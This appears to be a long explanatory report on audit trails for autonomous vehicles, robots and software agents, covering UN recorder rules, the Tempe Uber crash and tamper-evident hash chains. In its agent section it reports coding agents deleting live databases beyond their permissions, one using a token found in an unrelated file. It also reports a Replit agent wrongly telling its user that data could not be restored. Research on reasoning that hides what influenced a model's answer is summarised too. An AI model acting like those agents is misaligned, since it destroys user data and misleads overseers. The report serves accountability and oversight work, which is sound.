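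The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, tried a stricter rule and gave it up within months. An earlier version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, asked contributors to tag each change with the name and version of the AI tool that helped. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut the tag to "LLM", short for large language model, arguing that naming products was free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), replying on the developers' mailing list, recalled that the rule existed in case a court ruled against one model over copyright, or one model proved prone to a certain type of security flaw. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested recording what the AI had done, such as design, coding or testing. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports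 that the maintainers decided in October to drop the tag altogether.

Maintainers still want to know how a change came about, but contributors can now explain this in the covering email instead of the permanent change history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI-written code introduced a defect. The complaint is fair, though a patient investigator could still search the archived emails. The kernel has kept its rule on responsibility. According to the current Linux kernel documentation, only a human may sign off a change, and that person must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The project therefore puts more weight on recording who is responsible for the code than on who wrote it.

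If a project doesn't record which code changes an agent made, nobody can reliably work it out afterwards. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million code changes from 1,226 public projects, hid the labels that agents leave, and tested whether software could identify the agents' work. When the best detector in the full test flagged a change as an agent's, it was right about a third of the time. It relied mostly on the size of the change and the wordiness of the accompanying message. Messages from the agent Claude Code typically ran to 73 words, compared with 10 for humans. An agent that wrote shorter messages would presumably be harder to detect.

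The labels aren't dependable either, because several tools let users change them or switch them off. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the makers of coding agents should record authorship at the moment of each change. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft format for doing so, covers the contributing model and the related conversation with the agent. Several other toolmakers back it, according to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026), but in April Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reported only early interest from development teams.

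Better labels don't stop people from approving code they haven't read. Horikawa and colleagues describe a contribution to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion. Even at 400 lines an hour, a fast pace, reading the new lines would take about 22 hours. If a manager approves a change that size 20 minutes after it arrives, the audit trail will contain a valid approval from a named person who can't have checked the code.

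When a reviewer approves a batch of code changes at once, companies can make the record more accurate by logging the batch's size, how long the reviewer had it open, and whether the reviewer read the code or relied on tests. They can also require a separate approval for each change to safety-critical code, such as the code that applies a robot's brakes. If a company's rules require a person to read every line and nobody did, the accurate entry is a risk waiver with a name, a reason and an expiry date.

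## Recording what vehicles and robots do

Investigators need a recorder in the machine to find out what an autonomous system did at a given time, because a signed approval shows only what the company allowed it to do. For self-driving cars, the United Nations requires such a recorder and specifies almost every entry it must log.

### The recorder in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's help at up to 130 km/h. Drivers must stay available to take over, and may use the systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Every car with such a system must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The regulation defines the DSSAD as a system that lets people determine how the automated system and the driver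 interacted, which after a crash mostly means finding out which of them was driving.

Paragraph 8 lists 16 kinds of event that the recorder must log, many of which concern control of the car. It records when the driver switches the system on, when the system goes off, and whether the driver used the off switch or overrode the system by steering, accelerating or braking. It also logs each transition demand, the system's request that the driver take over, with one of eight reasons. These include a planned event such as a motorway exit, a system failure, and a driver who has unbuckled.

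Other entries record problems, such as a detected collision, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, or a severe failure of the system or the car. If the driver ignores a transition demand, the system has to minimise the risk by itself, for example by stopping, and the recorder logs that too. The remaining entries mark the start and end of lane changes, but to save memory, the recorder usually has to keep these only if something serious follows within 30 seconds.

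Each entry contains a flag, which is a code for the kind of event, along with the reason, the date and the time. The clock counts whole seconds and may be wrong by up to one second either way. If several events share a timestamp, the entries must still show their order. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running, which lets them match the entry to the version that the authority approved. An ordinary motorway commute might leave these three entries:

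| Date and time | Flag | Reason | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026, 07:42:10 | Activation | None needed | 3.1 |
| 4 May 2026, 07:58:31 | Transition demand | Planned event | 3.1 |
| 4 May 2026, 07:58:37 | Deactivation | Steering override | 3.1 |

The regulation doesn't set the size of the memory. A footnote gives a figure that UN experts were considering, 2,500 timestamps for six months of use, or about 14 a day. Someone who drives the commute above in both directions needs only six a day. A driver who switches the system on and off ten times a day could easily produce 30 entries, which would fill a memory of that size in 83 days. The recorder then overwrites the oldest entries first, so the entries for a minor collision could be gone by the time a claim arrives four months later.

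For cars and vans, investigators must be able to read the entries after an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard frontal and side crash tests, even if the vehicle has lost its main power supply. Lorries and buses can instead pass a separate shock test. Anyone with legal access can read the data through the diagnostic port that garages use, and the manufacturer must supply instructions.

The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" and gives erasure as an example of manipulation, but it doesn't require a hash chain or any other particular method. How hard the record is to alter therefore depends on the manufacturer and on what the approval authority will accept.

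### How a crash recorder differs

Many cars also carry an event data recorder (EDR), which saves speed, braking and similar readings for the seconds around a crash. These readings complement the flags, which don't include speed. But an EDR typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, as Chen and Hynd explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), a report by the British transport research company TRL. It may therefore save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or a cyclist.

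The UN's rules for EDRs also leave out the date, time, location and any information about the driver, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website. Regulation 157 partly compensates by letting investigators read both recorders together. The readout gives the flags from the 30 seconds before the EDR's trigger or, if there were none, the last time the system went on or off. Where privacy law forbids a date and time, the readout must show only how long before the trigger each event happened.

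Engineers and regulators have argued over how often an EDR should take a reading. In March 2026, the UN's expert group on recorders chose ten readings a second instead of two for the next version of the rules, despite manufacturers' objections to the extra work, according to meeting notes published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. At 63 km/h, a car travels almost nine metres between readings at two a second and less than two metres at ten a second.

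### What Regulation 185 adds

Regulation 157 was written for vehicles with a driver who can take over. A driverless taxi has no such driver, so its recorder needs to capture more data about the machine. The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for such cars on 24 June 2026 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, The Straits Times, 2026). The rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's safety case and on reports of how the cars perform in use.

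The new rules, UN Regulation 185, are not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

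Its recorder has to keep two kinds of data. The first is a list of time-stamped events, much like the flags in Regulation 157. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, these events include the system turning on or off, its fallback responses to trouble, and any exit from the conditions it was designed for. The second is time-series data, which consists of repeated readings of the car's movements and information from its sensors over a short period around a trigger such as a collision.

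Recordings must include images from the car's cameras. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the expert group on recorders set the period in April at seven seconds before to seven seconds after the trigger, and the final text in June included the last amendments to the recording rules. The data may be stored in the car or elsewhere. Either way, investigators must be able to retrieve it through an interface that follows a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. In a car with manual controls, the dashboard must be able to show when the system was on.

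TRL helped the British government decide which data to ask for, using a method similar to the one recommended earlier for the delivery robot. Its researchers asked crash investigators which data were essential and which were only nice to have, then tested the resulting list on invented accidents to see whether the data would be enough to explain what had happened. Chen and Hynd wanted the data to show how the system responded as well as who was in control, so that regulators could compare the system's behaviour with the manufacturer's safety claims.

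Suppliers are less enthusiastic. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), a statement from the European association of car suppliers, warns that demands for non-essential data could needlessly raise cloud storage costs. The delivery robot's figures give a rough idea of the amounts. Its four cameras produce about 3.3 megabytes of compressed video a second, so a 14-second clip is 46 megabytes. One clip a day for six months is 8.5 gigabytes, which is trivial for one car but adds up to 8.5 million gigabytes for a million cars. Most cars would presumably record far less than one clip a day, provided the trigger isn't too sensitive.

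OICA and CLEPA, the associations of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that the existing event data recorder (EDR) triggers for lorries and buses are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden deceleration, for instance, sets off the recorder too often for it to keep several months of time-series data. The companies have an interest in recording less, but their objection is reasonable, because a lorry that saves data at every sharp stop could run out of room for data from a crash.

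As with the delivery robot's clips, a near miss that doesn't set off a trigger may leave no images. The UN group has left near misses to a later phase, and in March its members still wanted to clarify what counts as a near miss and what recording them would contribute to safety.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to step in if necessary. The system kept far more data than Regulation 157 requires, and the US National Transportation Safety Board used that data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

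The car was travelling at about 71 km/h (44 mph) when its radar first detected Herzberg, more than 100 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | How the system labelled her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Other (laser scanner) | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to continue along the next lane |
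| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Found her partly in its own lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in its path, with no room left to steer around her; began a one-second wait |
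| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the wheel, which switched the system off |

The sensors detected an object in good time, but the software failed to predict its path correctly. Every time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It then had no evidence that Herzberg was moving and treated her as stationary. When the label stayed the same for a moment, the system assumed that she would continue along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and in any case Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crossing.

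The one-second wait was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they made the system delay its response while it checked the danger or the operator took over. If, after that second, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car would only slow down gradually and alert the operator.

The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second wait began. By a rough calculation, if it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it would have hit her at around 29 km/h instead of 63 km/h. The true figure would have been somewhat higher because brakes take time to reach full force, but slower impacts kill far fewer pedestrians.

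Volvo's automatic emergency brake might have helped, but Uber had disabled it while the experimental system was driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the brake switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was evaluating its own product, which is a reason for some caution.

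The operator was watching a television programme on her phone, and a camera inside the car showed investigators where she was looking. They gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

### What the flags would have kept

Regulation 157 wouldn't have applied to this car, because it doesn't cover the country or the kind of road where the car was driving. Still, the crash is a good test of the recorder the regulation requires, because investigators know so much about what happened.

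| Fact about the crash | With Regulation 157's flags alone |
|---|---|
| The system had been driving for 19 minutes | Kept |
| Which software was running | Kept |
| The operator switched the system off by steering | Kept |
| The car hit something | Kept, if the car detected the collision |
| The operator acted 0.02 seconds before impact | Order kept, interval lost |
| The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact | Lost |
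| The labels and predicted paths kept changing | Lost |
| The system waited a second before slowing down | Lost |
| The car's speed | Lost |
| The operator was looking at her phone | Lost |

The flags would probably also not have recorded the car's last-moment slowdown. The regulation limits its emergency flag to manoeuvres meant to avoid or soften an imminent collision, and Uber's system had only begun to brake gently.

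On their own, the surviving entries would misleadingly suggest that a human driver took control and hit someone, because they would show the operator overriding the system by steering and then a collision. The clock is allowed to be wrong by a second, so nobody could tell from the flags that she had only a fiftieth of a second to act. Uber's one-second wait is no longer than that permitted error, so even an extra flag for the wait would have been hard to place in time.

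An EDR would have recorded the speed if the impact had triggered it, which is uncertain when a large car hits a pedestrian. The recorder in Regulation 185 would be much more useful, because its images start seven seconds before the trigger and would cover the whole period from the first radar detection. Investigators could watch Herzberg cross the road and see that the car hardly slowed. According to notes published by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group has also agreed on a definition of "detected objects" for the recorder. If those entries include each object's label and update several times a second, investigators could also see the system switch her label between vehicle, other and bicycle.

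A recorder in the car would not have captured why Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking or chose a one-second delay. Engineers and managers made those decisions, so the development record should state who made each one and why.

### Black boxes for robots

Robots have no equivalent of the UN's vehicle forum, so it is mainly researchers who have pushed for a standard recorder. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed the ethical black box, the flight recorder for robots described earlier. They wanted it to record continuously. A car's EDR keeps only a few seconds of data, but a care robot that fails to call for help may have started to go wrong hours before anyone noticed.

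Recording the inputs and outputs is fairly easy. Many robots run on ROS, free software in which separate programs handle vision, planning and movement and exchange messages. Engineers already save these messages to find faults. A recorder that receives the same messages can log that the vision program detected an obstacle and that the planner sent a command to turn, without any change to either program.

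In 2022 Winfield and colleagues published *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a draft open standard for data recorders in robots that deal directly with people, such as companions and toys. The recorder can be a separate device or software inside the robot. Software is cheaper, but it may stop when the robot's computer crashes, which is often the moment an investigator wants to examine.

The research group has used such recorders in its staged accidents, including the exoskeleton case, but the group itself designed the recorder, the accident and the investigation. Having an outside team investigate an unplanned failure would be a harder test.

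The draft standard is voluntary for makers of social robots, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is binding. It requires machines whose behaviour changes as they learn to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The rule is meant to let authorities check that the machine complies, and it doesn't give an injured person a right to see the data.

### What a recorder cannot store

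The damaging choices in Tempe were rules that people had written and investigators could read. It is harder to explain why the labels kept changing. Perception software usually relies on neural networks, programs that turn an image or a laser scan into a label through millions of multiplications. Training sets the numbers in those multiplications, and no step corresponds to a reason such as "the wheels look like a bicycle's".

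A recorder doesn't need to save every intermediate result, because engineers can recompute them later from the image and a saved copy of the network. Saving them would also take a lot of space. A network that produces 10 million 2-byte values per image, at 15 images a second, would generate 300 megabytes a second for one camera, nearly twice the raw output of all four cameras on the delivery robot.

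That makes it more useful to record the input and the network's version and settings, which engineers need for an exact replay. Ordinary compressed video may not be good enough. Compression alters small details, and a network that scored two labels almost equally might output the other label for the altered image. It may be worth saving the original images for a few seconds around a trigger, despite their size.

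Engineers can use an exact replay to test how changes to the input affect the output. They can erase the bicycle from the image and see whether the network now recognises a pedestrian, or brighten the scene and see whether the label stops changing. These tests show what would have changed the output, and that is often enough to fix the fault. They don't explain the network's behaviour in general, and a network that passes the test on one image may fail on the next.

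Some tools produce a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested several of these tools by replacing much of what a network had learned with random numbers. Some of the tools still produced almost the same map, so their maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned. An investigator who found such a map in a robot's log could easily mistake it for an explanation.

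Newer designs may leave even less to record. Uber's system passed labels and predicted paths from one stage to the next, so the investigators could trace the error through the stages. Some companies now train a single large network to go from camera images almost directly to a driving path. Designers can add an output that lists the objects around the car so that the list can be recorded, but the driving path may not depend on it.

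## Recording what software agents do

A software agent is easier to record than a robot because almost all its inputs and outputs are text. The language model inside the agent can't act by itself. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open-source project's common format for monitoring data, each call to a model produces either a response or a request for a tool call. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, such as looking up an order or running a command, then gives the model the result, and it can log every step as it happens.

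### What the record should contain

Investigators first need to know which agent acted and for whom. A robot has a serial number, but a company may start thousands of copies of a software agent in a day, each running for a few minutes. Every copy therefore needs its own identifier, and the record should include the person or team the copy was working for.

The record should also give the versions of the model and its standing instructions. The inputs to record include the user's request and every email, document and web page the agent read. Attackers sometimes hide commands in such pages, so an investigator may need the exact text. For each tool call, the record should include the parameters, the result and the permissions in force at the time. It should also include any human approval and an identifier that links the agents' records when one agent hands work to another.

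In the invented trace below, the delivery-robot company uses one agent to handle complaints and another to make payments. A gateway, a program that all the agents' requests pass through, writes several of the records.

| No. | Time | Event | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Session start | Complaints agent 2.3, working for the customer service team; model and instruction versions; may read orders and refund up to £50 | Gateway |
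| 2 | 14:02:11 | Input | Customer's email: order 5512 came late and cold | Mail server |
| 3 | 14:02:14 | Tool call | Look up order 5512. Result: 71 minutes late, price £84 | Gateway |
| 4 | 14:02:19 | Tool call refused | Refund £84: over the £50 limit | Gateway |
| 5 | 14:09:40 | Human approval | Team leader allows an £84 refund for order 5512 only | Approval tool |
| 6 | 14:09:42 | Handover | Payments agent 1.8 to refund £84; link to record 5 | Gateway |
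| 7 | 14:09:45 | Payments agent's tool call | Refund £84 to the customer's card. Result: bank reference 90317 | Payment service |
| 8 | 14:09:50 | Summary | "Refunded £84 after approval" | Complaints agent |

The gateway refused the first refund because it exceeded the agent's limit, and record 5 shows why the money went out anyway. The payments agent never received the email or the approval, so without the link in record 6, its log would contain an £84 refund and no reason for it.

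Record 8 is the only one in which an agent describes its own work. If the payment had failed, the complaints agent might have written the same sentence, and an auditor who relied on it would have counted a refund that the customer never received.

### Who should do the logging

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety, divides the work between the companies that build agents and those that use them. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include staff of AI companies, government institutes and universities. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised people be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards.

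Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results, and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering, and use them to raise alerts and respond to incidents. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software coordinating them has to keep their audit trails consistent.

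This division makes sense because the developer knows where the software can observe the agent, and the deployer knows which actions could do damage. But it leaves deployers dependent on developers, because deployers can't turn on logging that hasn't been built, and the principles aren't binding. The rule for several agents also assumes a single coordinator. If the payments agent belonged to a bank, the robot company and the bank would have to agree on shared identifiers in advance.

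Under a separate principle, traceable identity, credentials should expire, cover only stated actions and belong to only one agent. The companion report describes growing support for "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which an agent presents proof of its own identity and of the authority the user gave it, instead of logging in as the user.

### Two unfinished formats

Developers have no settled format for recording what software agents do. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is one candidate. It defines names for the fields in a span, the record of a single operation such as a run of an agent. The fields include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and both the model the software requested and the model that responded. Recording both models helps because a request for "gpt-4" might reach a specific version such as "gpt-4-0613".

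The conventions require only the type of operation and the name of the model's provider in every case. Developers have to opt in to record the agent's instructions and messages, so a company can follow the conventions without recording what the agent was told. That default protects privacy and is enough to spot slow or failing calls, but it would give an accident investigator very little evidence.

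The conventions are also still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and, as of 21 August, still marked them "Development" and had not made an official release.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format designed for audits. Every record has twelve required fields, including the agent's identifier and version, the type of action, its outcome and the fingerprint of the previous record. One field shows whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. If a policy check blocks a decision, the software must log the refusal before the action could have run, because a refusal logged later doesn't prove that anything stopped the agent.

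This document is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Many drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, go no further. This one has a single author, is marked "work in progress", and expires on 19 February 2027. It also contains mistakes about the rules it is meant to satisfy. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, which the Omnibus had already postponed, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, as a standard on life-cycle processes.

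The draft's example trace covers a £500 payment in six records: the start of the session, a request to check the payment against sanctions lists, the result, the decision to pay, the transfer and the end of the session. The second record is labelled as written before the sanctions check ran, but it includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which no program could have known in advance. This is probably a mistake, but it shows that an auditor can't rely on the label alone. An outside timestamp, which the draft makes optional, would be better proof.

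A more serious limitation is that the format forbids raw inputs and outputs and stores only their fingerprints. Companies may keep the text in a separate system. If they delete it, the trail can show that the agent paid £500 but not whom it paid. The format also has no dedicated field for the person or team the agent acted for.

### The agent's account and the system's record

Sharif's draft treats records that an agent writes about itself as weaker evidence than records written by the surrounding system, because the agent could leave out or alter something without anyone noticing. For agents whose identity an outside authority has confirmed, the draft recommends that a separate program, such as a gateway, write the records and sign them with its own key.

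In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

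Crane asked the agent why it had done this and published its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, that it hadn't read Railway's documentation, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had broken its rules.

Investigators could check the claim that nobody asked for a deletion against the saved instructions, and search the tool log for any visit to Railway's documentation. But no log could confirm that the agent "guessed". The model produced that explanation afterwards, in answer to a question, and it may just be a plausible account of the conversation so far. The passage Crane quotes also omits the token, without which the deletion could not have happened.

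Railway's version of the incident is much more useful. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces the same deletion command and confirms that it arrived with a valid token for the whole account. The provider's system handled it like a command from any other script. A log of that request could show what happened to the volume and which token was used, but nothing in the token would identify the agent. If the agent had had its own token with narrow permissions, it would have been identifiable and probably unable to delete the volume.

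The human accounts also needed checking. A day after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether customers could create tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab lists several kinds, but concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token.

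An earlier incident is a plainer example of an agent getting the facts wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent then told the user, Jason Lemkin, that the rollback function couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Anyone in that position should look for saved copies before accepting the agent's claim that data is lost.

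System records also have gaps. An agent that can run commands may carry out hundreds of actions with one script, and a gateway might log only the script's name. The computer the agent runs on and the databases and outside services it accesses should therefore keep records too.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This appears to provide the record of reasons that a robot's neural network can't. To test whether the reasoning reflects what influenced the answer, researchers plant a hint, check whether it changes the answer, and then see whether the reasoning mentions it.

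*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), an overview from November, describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote out a calculation that led to 4, but an analysis of its internal workings found that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. Some of the overview's other evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are years out of date.

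*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), published in October, reports more hopeful results from experiments on eleven models. The simple version hid the answer to a multiple-choice question in a block of metadata, and another AI model judged whether the reasoning referred to it. In the harder version, the model had to calculate the answer from the hint. The tests used questions that each model could already answer, so that it wouldn't follow the hint merely because it was stuck. The conclusion is that reasoning remains a useful guide when a model has to do some work to use the hint. Recorded reasoning should therefore help investigators more with complicated actions than with simple ones, such as obeying a command hidden in an email.

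Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) uses counterfactual experiments to check whether changing part of a request changes the model's behaviour. Some of the reasoning it collected left out important parts of the decision, and nobody could have predicted the model's action from that reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (March 2026) measured how often 12 reasoning models acknowledged in their reasoning the hints that influenced their answers. They did so in 7,161 of 10,276 influenced answers, or 69.7%, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The measured rate also depended on the judging method. For Qwen3.5-27B, a single AI judge found an acknowledgement in 68.3% of cases, while a two-stage process found one in 98.9%.

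Earlier results were worse. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. The newer figures may reflect better models, different hints or more lenient judges, so the difference does not establish a trend.

Companies should still save the reasoning, because investigators can use it to decide where to look. If it mentions an instruction in an email, they can open the email and check, but they can't rule out an email just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. In the March study, a reader who assumed that anything left out of the reasoning had no influence would have been wrong about three answers in ten. The same caution applies when another AI model reads the reasoning. Nobody knows how well a rate measured on quiz questions applies to an agent that handles refunds.

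### Why a second run may differ

An agent may take a different course when engineers run it again to check its account of the first run. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. Some providers let the user fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

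The software can always pick the most probable word, which removes the deliberate randomness. Small numerical differences remain because computers round their results, so the order of additions can affect the last digit. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. This rarely matters, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software picks, and the model then continues from a different word.

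Such differences add up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps and has a 99% chance of repeating each one exactly, it will repeat the whole run only about 60% of the time.

The agent's surroundings change too. Somebody edits a web page, a customer sends another email, or the provider withdraws the model. The command that deleted PocketOS's volume would have a different effect today because Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours.

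Engineers can avoid many of these problems by saving the result of every tool call and giving the model those results instead of live ones. They can then rerun the agent 100 times from just before the harmful step. If it deletes the volume in 30 of those runs, they know the first deletion wasn't a fluke, and they can test whether a new instruction reduces the number of deletions. They still won't know why the agent deleted the volume in the original run.

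This kind of replay works only while the agent repeats its original steps. If it calls a tool it didn't use the first time, the log has no result to return, and the engineers have to make one up or stop the replay. They also need the full text of the instructions, messages and results, since a trail that stores only fingerprints contains no text for the model to read.

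## Protecting records against alteration and loss

A company that keeps its own logs can edit them after an accident, and a crash can erase the latest entries. Cryptography can expose many alterations but can't prevent them. Protection against loss depends mostly on when and where the system stores each record.

### A chain of three records

In a hash chain, each record carries the fingerprint, or hash, of the one before. The example below chains three speed readings that the delivery robot took, a tenth of a second apart, as it hit the pedestrian. To keep the arithmetic short, it uses a toy fingerprint, calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the speed and keeping the last two digits.

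| Record | Speed (cm/s) | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 00 | 50 |
| 2 | 148 | 50 | 98 |
| 3 | 35 | 98 | 29 |

Suppose someone at the company changes the speed in record 2 to 60, so that the robot appears to have braked before the collision. An auditor who repeats the sum gets 50 × 3 + 60 = 210, which gives a fingerprint of 10. The stored fingerprint is 98, so the check fails at record 2. If the forger also changes the stored fingerprint to 10, the check fails at record 3, which still lists 98 as the previous fingerprint.

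The toy rule is easy to cheat, because a speed of 248 would also produce 98. Real systems often use SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. It also runs quickly. In tests by Nakrani, recording an event in a hash chain took 93 times as long as adding a plain entry to a list, but still only a tiny fraction of the time an AI model takes to answer.

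### What a bare chain misses

The forger can then change record 3's previous fingerprint to 10 and its own to 65. The chain now runs 50, 10, 65, and every check passes. SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because anyone can compute it. Nakrani's library checks a chain by recomputing every fingerprint, so whoever keeps the log could probably rebuild the chain about as quickly as the library checks it. Nakrani acknowledges that a chain alone doesn't protect against this.

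Deleting records from the end of the chain is even easier. If the company deletes record 3, the last reading is gone, but the first two records still form a valid chain. Security researchers call this a truncation attack.

Auditors cannot detect records deleted from the end of a bare chain by replaying it, so Ojewale and colleagues are wrong to write that replaying such a chain confirms that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. Their prototype starts every chain with the fixed word "GENESIS", so deleting the first records would break the chain, but nothing marks the last record. An auditor has to learn from another source how many records there should be or what the final fingerprint was. The paper suggests anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service, but only as an option.

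Tests can easily miss this weakness. Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events in 2,000 random trials, and the library detected every change, including all 500 deletions. The trials presumably never deleted the last event, since a chain without it is still valid. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The bare chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last. It also failed to detect any forks, in which the log's keeper shows different people different histories that begin the same way.

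### Signatures and changing keys

The recorder can add a digital signature to each entry using a private key, and anyone can check the signature using the matching public key. An intruder who gets into the storage but doesn't have the private key can no longer rebuild the chain. The company has the key, so it can still rewrite the records and sign them again.

Some designs also protect old entries from an intruder who steals the key. *EmLog* (2017), a paper on logging for small devices, describes an early scheme by Schneier and Kelsey in which the recorder replaces its secret key with a hash of that key after each entry. Nobody can reverse the hash, so someone who steals the current key can't recover earlier keys to forge old entries. An outside verifier holds the first key and can compute all the later ones.

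The thief can still cut entries off the end of the log, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out. Later schemes address this with a single code that covers all the entries so far and changes with each new one. But a company that secretly kept a copy of the first key could still rebuild the whole log.

### Proving one record out of 100,000

To show that an old record belongs to a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later hash. A Merkle tree makes this check much shorter. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains.

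With four records, the recorder combines the hashes of records 1 and 2, combines those of 3 and 4, and then combines the two results into the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the company supplies record 3, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor can compute the root from these and compare it with the one on file, without seeing the other three records.

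Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 16 levels of pairing holds 65,536 records and one with 17 holds 131,072, so 100,000 records need 17 levels. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, the proof is 17 × 32 = 544 bytes. In tests by Beshane, building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one proof took 4 millionths of a second.

After altering a record, someone would find a Merkle tree no harder to rebuild than a hash chain. The tree's main advantage is that one root can represent a large batch of records, so it is easy to give someone else a copy of the root.

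### Outside witnesses

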